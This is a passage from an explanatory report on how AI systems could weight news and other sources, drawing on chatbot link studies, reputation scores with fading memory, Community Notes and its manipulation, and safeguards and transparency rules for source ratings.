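Businesses can also influence chatbots without inventing a news story. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes research at Simon Fraser University in Canada on stem cell treatments, which some clinics sell for conditions the treatments haven't been shown to help. The researchers asked six chatbots common questions about autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, using five cities as locations. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 49.1% went to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses selling treatments, and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

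Businesses received 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. The chatbots were all asked the same questions, so a high share of commercial links is evidently avoidable. However, the researchers counted links, and a chatbot might link to a clinic's page while warning against its treatment.

About 17% of the business links led to clinics that don't offer stem cells but do offer a behavioural therapy for autism, which the questions had not mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells just to appear in searches. Retrieval based on similarity favours such pages because they match the question, whatever the clinic sells.

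The priors in the reranking study include no source type for a company that sells the treatment it describes, so software might label a clinic's page an organisation report and give it a prior of 0.70, the same as a medical society's. To prevent this reliably, a developer would need to add a separate type for sellers, with a low prior for their claims about treatments they sell.

Clinics also complicate any downgrade of an official page about autism, because a clinic's page may take its place in the results. Before changing a weight, a developer should run the same set of questions with the old and new values and see which sites move up. The change has worked if the medical society's page rises, but users may be worse off if a clinic's page does.

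## Updating rules that resist partisanship and capture

The weight a developer gives a source in search results should follow real changes in the source's accuracy, and neither the source's political opponents nor whoever controls the ratings should be able to move it easily. The simplest approach is to count how many of the source's claims turn out to be right.

### Scores with fading memory

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for traders on auction sites that would also work for news sources. If r of a source's checked claims were right and s were wrong, then:

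score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A source's score is the number of its claims found to be right plus 1, divided by the number checked plus 2. The score estimates the chance that the source's next claim will be right. An unchecked source scores 0.5, and a single correct claim raises the score to 0.67. After hundreds of checks, the added 1 and 2 hardly matter, and the score is close to the share of claims that were right.

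ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that this basic model assumes behaviour never changes, which is exactly wrong for a source in decline. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. If a rater checks a source once a year, the totals become:

new r = λ × old r + right claims this year

new s = λ × old s + wrong claims this year

With λ at 1 the rater forgets nothing, and with λ at 0 only the latest year counts.

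As an example, a rater checks 100 random claims from a newspaper every year. For ten years 99 of them are right, but then the newspaper declines and only 70 are. The table shows its score under three rules, leaving out the added 1 and 2. (With them, the scores for halving are 0.842 and 0.770.)

| Rule | After one bad year | After two bad years | Claims that effectively count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all years | 0.964 | 0.942 | 1,100 |
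| Halve old evidence each year | 0.845 | 0.772 | 300 |
| Keep a tenth of old evidence each year | 0.729 | 0.703 | 122 |

The plain average is a very poor way to detect decline. Three in ten of the newspaper's new claims are wrong, but its average of 0.964 is still higher than that of a newspaper that has always been 95% accurate.

But faster forgetting also makes the score more sensitive to luck, because it rests on fewer claims. The last column gives the size of an ordinary sample that would be equally noisy after eleven years. A source that is always 95% accurate would score below 0.93 in about 14% of years if the rater kept only a tenth, in about 6% with halving, and almost never with the plain average.

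Fast forgetting also lets a bad source recover quickly. With halving, a source that spent ten years at 70 and then had one year at 99 would score 0.845, the same as the good newspaper after its first bad year. After three good years it would score 0.954. An owner could pay for careful reporting for three years, then use the restored trust to spread false stories before an election. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar trick on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by rating each other and making some honest sales.

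A developer could make this harder by calculating both the plain average and the halving score and using the lower one. The good newspaper would still fall to 0.845 after one bad year, but the recovering source would score only 0.767 after three good ones. That is too harsh on a source that has really reformed, so it should be able to earn a faster upgrade by passing a much larger check of its recent work.

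A score with fading memory estimates the accuracy of the source's next articles, not of its archive. The newspaper's articles from the ten good years are still 99% accurate, so giving them a weight based on 0.772 would be a mistake. The developer should therefore keep each year's results as well as the running score. The record also has to follow a source that changes its name, as Hindawi's journals did, because otherwise the source would start again at 0.5.

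### Counting recent articles more

Eldifrawi and colleagues tested a related rule on 300 websites and 25,141 articles in a system they call DCEF. Each article's weight is:

weight = 1 / (years since the site's newest article + 1)

An article from the newest year counts fully, and one from nine years earlier counts a tenth as much. Older articles lose weight more slowly this way than with halving. The newspaper in the example would get 0.894 after one bad year and 0.850 after two.

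DCEF hides each article's source site from its language model, Llama 3.3, which compares the article with Google search results and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. A simple classifier then uses the shares of these labels, weighted by date, to predict which of five factuality grades Media Bias/Fact Check gave the site. The predictions were correct 95% of the time with the date weights and 90% without them.

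That gain comes from very few websites, since errors fell from nine to four. An appendix mentions 91 test sites, which fits these percentages. Even if the weights corrected five sites and introduced no new errors, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The researchers also didn't test whether the weights detect a decline. Each site had one fixed grade, so they could measure only how well the system reproduced that grade. The correction they explain most fully raised the grade of CBS Sports. They had 16 accurate articles from 2017 to 2020 and two faulty ones from 2016. The weights raised the accurate share from 89% to 90%, just enough to move the site from "mostly factual" to "high". They report the same pattern for CNET, although Wikipedia's editors trust CNET's recent articles less than its old ones. A proper test would use sources that declined on known dates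 and measure how many months the score took to fall.

Checking facts by web search is also partly circular. DCEF enters the article into Google and treats the results as trustworthy evidence, but those results may include the same article, copies of it, or reports by other outlets that relied on it. DCEF could therefore confirm a false story because a famous outlet published it, and might find no support for a true scoop from a small outlet. The model's labels had a correlation of 0.89 with those of three human annotators, but that average could hide failures on such stories. The final grades have a similar problem, because the classifier learns to imitate Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and would copy any bias in them.

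When a site has few articles, a single mistake can decide its credibility rating. The researchers had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article carried 71% of the total weight, so when the model misjudged it, the site moved from medium to high credibility. The system also rated Fox News highly credible from one accurate article. It made no errors of this kind on sites with at least eight articles, so a developer should probably not change how much its system trusts a site until it has checked at least eight recent articles.

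### Agreement across political camps

Someone still has to decide which claims are wrong, and on political subjects many people won't accept that person's judgement. Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections to posts, handles this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that X uses to predict each rating:

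predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this particular rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of opinion. If both are positive or both are negative, the predicted rating rises.

A computer finds the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The scale comes from the raters' past ratings, so nobody labels them as left or right. X normally shows a note to everyone only if the note's intercept, i_n, is above 0.40.

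A simplified example shows why a large majority isn't enough. Raters in one camp have a position of −0.5 and raters in the other have +0.5, μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous, and there is no penalty. If both camps rate a note 1 (helpful), i_n is 0.83 and the note appears. If the first camp rates it 1 and the second rates it 0, i_n is 0.33 and the note stays hidden, even if the first camp has nine times as many raters and the average rating is therefore 0.9.

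A developer could use the same formula to rate sources instead of notes. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can rate sources reasonably well. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked about 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers weighted Democrats and Republicans equally, the results correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of professional fact-checkers.

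People might rate sources differently if they knew their ratings had consequences. In *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* (2020), Epstein, Pennycook and Rand told half of their 984 participants their answers would inform social media rankings. This made the ratings more politically polarised, but they still agreed closely with those of fact-checkers. That is encouraging, though individual survey respondents are much less of a threat than an organised campaign.

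Neither experiment shows that the public would notice a decline. Pennycook and Rand found that the crowd did much worse when people who didn't know a site were left out. Apparently people distrust unfamiliar sites, which helps because many false news sites are obscure. But the same distrust would also lower the rating of a good local newspaper and protect a famous one that had stopped checking its facts.

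### Speed and manipulation

Community Notes is slow compared with the spread of posts on social media. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while the average half-life of a post's reposts is 6.25 hours. But a day's delay is trivial for revising source weights, since Wikipedia's editors took more than two years to downgrade CNET.

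A developer might want to count how often each outlet repeats claims that notes have corrected. This requires matching notes to articles, which is error-prone. When Arora and colleagues matched notes from X to Bluesky posts making the same claims, 72.6% of their system's matches were correct. At that error rate, a person would need to check the matches before they counted against a source.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that an AI writer built by X's own team produced 52% of the Community Notes shown in June 2026. The number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since X first admitted AI writers in September 2025. People still decide which notes appear, and the writer's code is public. But DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X runs all six AI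 writers that dominate the system. If X directed its writers away from a subject, raters would have fewer notes on it to choose from.

Organised groups can also fake agreement. Using X's public data, Selvam and colleagues simulated a coordinated group and found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note. Their simulation covered only the core formula, and X has other protections, such as requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side of the opinion scale.

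In response to the study, X added a check based on ratings it requests from contributors. If a note's score from those ratings differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't easily choose which notes X will ask them about, so they need many more accounts. If X asked a random 1% of accounts about each note, attackers would need about a hundred times as many. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, which gives them a stake in the result, but they reported a serious weakness in their own product.

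A coordinated group may find it easier to block agreement than to fake it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. A coordinated group could suppress 90% of the helpful notes it targeted if it made up 5% to 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were. In one set of simulations, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were hardly affected. A sudden drop in the share of notes appearing for one side could therefore warn of manipulation, if the system can identify which side each note favours.

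Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative politicians' posts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they protected, and an unusually high share of notes on 84 posts lost their helpful status. The accounts were sometimes right about the notes, and other raters may have contributed to the loss of status.

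The owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a Community Note that had already appeared, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. People who wanted to protect a declining newspaper could organize votes against a downgrade of its trust rating in the same way.

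### Facts on which the camps disagree

A serious objection is that if a developer changes a source's weight only when both camps agree, and the camps never agree on a polarised subject, the source can keep its weight however inaccurate it becomes.

The evidence largely supports the objection. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied the notes that called a post misleading. About 12% were rated helpful, 3% were rated unhelpful, and 85% never got a verdict. During four elections, notes about the election did worse than notes in general:

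| Election | Election notes rated helpful | All notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation, on which the camps have little reason to disagree, succeeded 39% of the time. Some of the election notes may have been bad, so these figures don't show how many good ones the system missed. A more recent NewsGuard study started with claims known to be false. X had failed to flag 93.1% of those NewsGuard examined about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' October 2026 report on the study, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

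Some of those claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures suggest that polarisation is a better explanation than the system protecting him. About 3% of Musk's posts with proposed notes ended up with a helpful one, compared with under 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign account.

Good evidence can sometimes produce agreement across partisan lines. Notes that cited professional fact-checkers were rated helpful 21% of the time, though those notes may have dealt with easier subjects. Such agreement is still too rare to be the only basis for changing how much an AI system trusts a source.

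Fading memory is a partial answer because the old evidence shrinks even if nothing replaces it. Suppose raters agree on none of the newspaper's claims after its ten good years. If the old evidence halves each year and the formula again includes the added 1 and 2, the newspaper's score would be 0.98 after one year, 0.87 after five and 0.54 after ten. Its old authority would eventually disappear, but far too slowly to help in the next election. Fading memory would also let partisans damage a sound source just by refusing to agree about it.

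A better rule is to treat a stalemate as a reason to investigate. If the camps can't agree on a source within, say, three months, the developer could have people outside the dispute check a random sample of the source's claims. Raters may also agree more easily on narrower questions. People who disagree about vaccines might still agree on whether the CDC published new data with its changed page, or whether its own scientists reviewed the text. Negative answers would justify lowering the page's weight without a vote on whether vaccines cause autism.

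### Safeguards for the rating process

To protect the investigation from people who want a particular result, a developer should set the criteria before choosing which sources to check. They should specify what counts as a serious error, how quickly a source must correct one, and how many errors lead to a downgrade. This prevents raters from tightening the standard for a source they dislike, which Wikipedia's editors can do because they have no fixed standard of evidence. Sources will adapt to whatever the criteria reward, so the criteria should reward only accuracy and corrections.

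Fixed criteria are little use if critics choose which claims to check, so the claims should be a random sample, and a large enough one. In the first section's example, checking 100 claims instead of 20, and downgrading any source with ten or more errors, would cut wrongful downgrades from 26% to about 3% and missed declines from 18% to about 6%. A dishonest rater could keep drawing samples until one gave the desired result, so the developer should announce the sampling method in advance and use the first sample drawn.

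Reviewers should not know which outlet published a claim. They may still guess, so the developer should ask them to name the outlet and check how often they are right. Eldifrawi and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.3, using articles from 60 sites that it had probably not seen in training. In three attempts, it never identified the right site. Hiding the source was unusually easy in this test because half of the sites were new.

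Reviewers can still recognize an article's politics when the source's name is hidden. To test for political bias, the developer can swap the parties in a sample of claims and the evidence for them, then have different reviewers judge the swapped versions. For example, a false story about a Republican senator's vote becomes an equally false story about a Democratic senator's vote. If reviewers call the first a serious error and the second a minor one, they are judging the parties by different standards. The swap works well for stories about votes or spending, but many claims, including most about vaccines, have no natural counterpart for the other party.

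Using several raters protects against capture of any one of them, but only if they have different funders and methods. A captured rater can also do less damage if the developer uses the middle score instead of the average. If five raters give a source 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, both the average and the middle score are 0.84. If someone captures the last rater and makes it report 0, the average falls to 0.66 but the middle score falls only to 0.82. They would need to capture three of the five raters to control the middle score completely. Using several raters would also leave a developer less exposed to pressure on one company, such as the US government's restrictions on NewsGuard's customers.

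Limiting how fast a source's weight can change would give people time to notice a mistake or an attack. If weights could change by at most 0.1 every three months, a false scandal could do only modest damage before someone investigated it. But a source that deserved to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would take a year and a half to do so. The developer therefore needs an emergency exception for cases like a hacked site or altered records. An emergency cut should end automatically after a few weeks unless a full review confirms it, because otherwise people would use the exception to avoid the limit.

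The developer should also publish a log of every change, with the old and new weights, the date, the claims checked and the errors found. Outsiders could then look for flaws, as researchers did with Community Notes. X publishes that system's code and ratings, which let them discover how it fails on election claims and how a small group could suppress notes. Truong and colleagues could not run the same tests on Meta's or TikTok's versions because neither company gives access to its data or algorithm. Openness also helps attackers, and Selvam and colleagues used the public data to plan their simulated attack. X delays the data by 48 hours, and a developer could similarly wait until a review had finished before naming the claims in its sample.

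Appeals can correct errors that the log reveals. A source should be able to show that a claim marked as false was true, and someone who took no part in the first decision should judge the appeal. But sources will appeal only ratings that are too low, and rich sources will appeal more often. If outsiders can't also challenge ratings that are too high, appeals will gradually raise ratings, especially for large publishers.

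Each rating should have an expiry date, perhaps two years after the check. This would help a reformed newspaper whose critics have no interest in reviewing it, and it would catch a trusted one that declined quietly. An expired rating should lead to a new check rather than return to its earlier level, because otherwise a captured agency could regain its old authority by waiting or by cutting the raters' funding.

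A developer could afford to check the largest sources regularly. Checking 100 claims a year from each of 1,000 sources, at 15 minutes per claim, would take 25,000 hours a year, or the work of about 14 full-time staff. Difficult claims would take much longer, but AI systems could gather the evidence for many of the easy ones.

### What the EU's training summaries reveal

None of these safeguards would stop a developer from ignoring its own rules, so outsiders need some way to check. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

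Such a list could cover most of a developer's scraped text, since a small share of domains usually supplies a large share of the content. Outsiders can check whether a large newspaper, government agency or state broadcaster is among a developer's main sources, and can compare the lists for successive models. If a developer said it had stopped scraping a publisher of fake papers but the publisher's domain was still on the new list, the developer would have to explain why.

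But the template doesn't include the weight of each domain. A newspaper could be listed whether the developer repeated its articles seven times or used only a tenth of them. The list also doesn't show which years a domain's pages came from, so nobody could use it to check a rating tied to particular dates, like CNET's. If a domain disappears from the list, the developer may have downgraded it, but the site may also have blocked the developer's crawler or shrunk relative to others. Copies of its articles could still be in the training data under other domains.

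The summary covers training, so it also omits how a chatbot ranks the pages it finds in a search. To let outsiders check a downgrade, a developer would have to publish more than the template requires, including the old and new weights and the subjects and dates they apply to.
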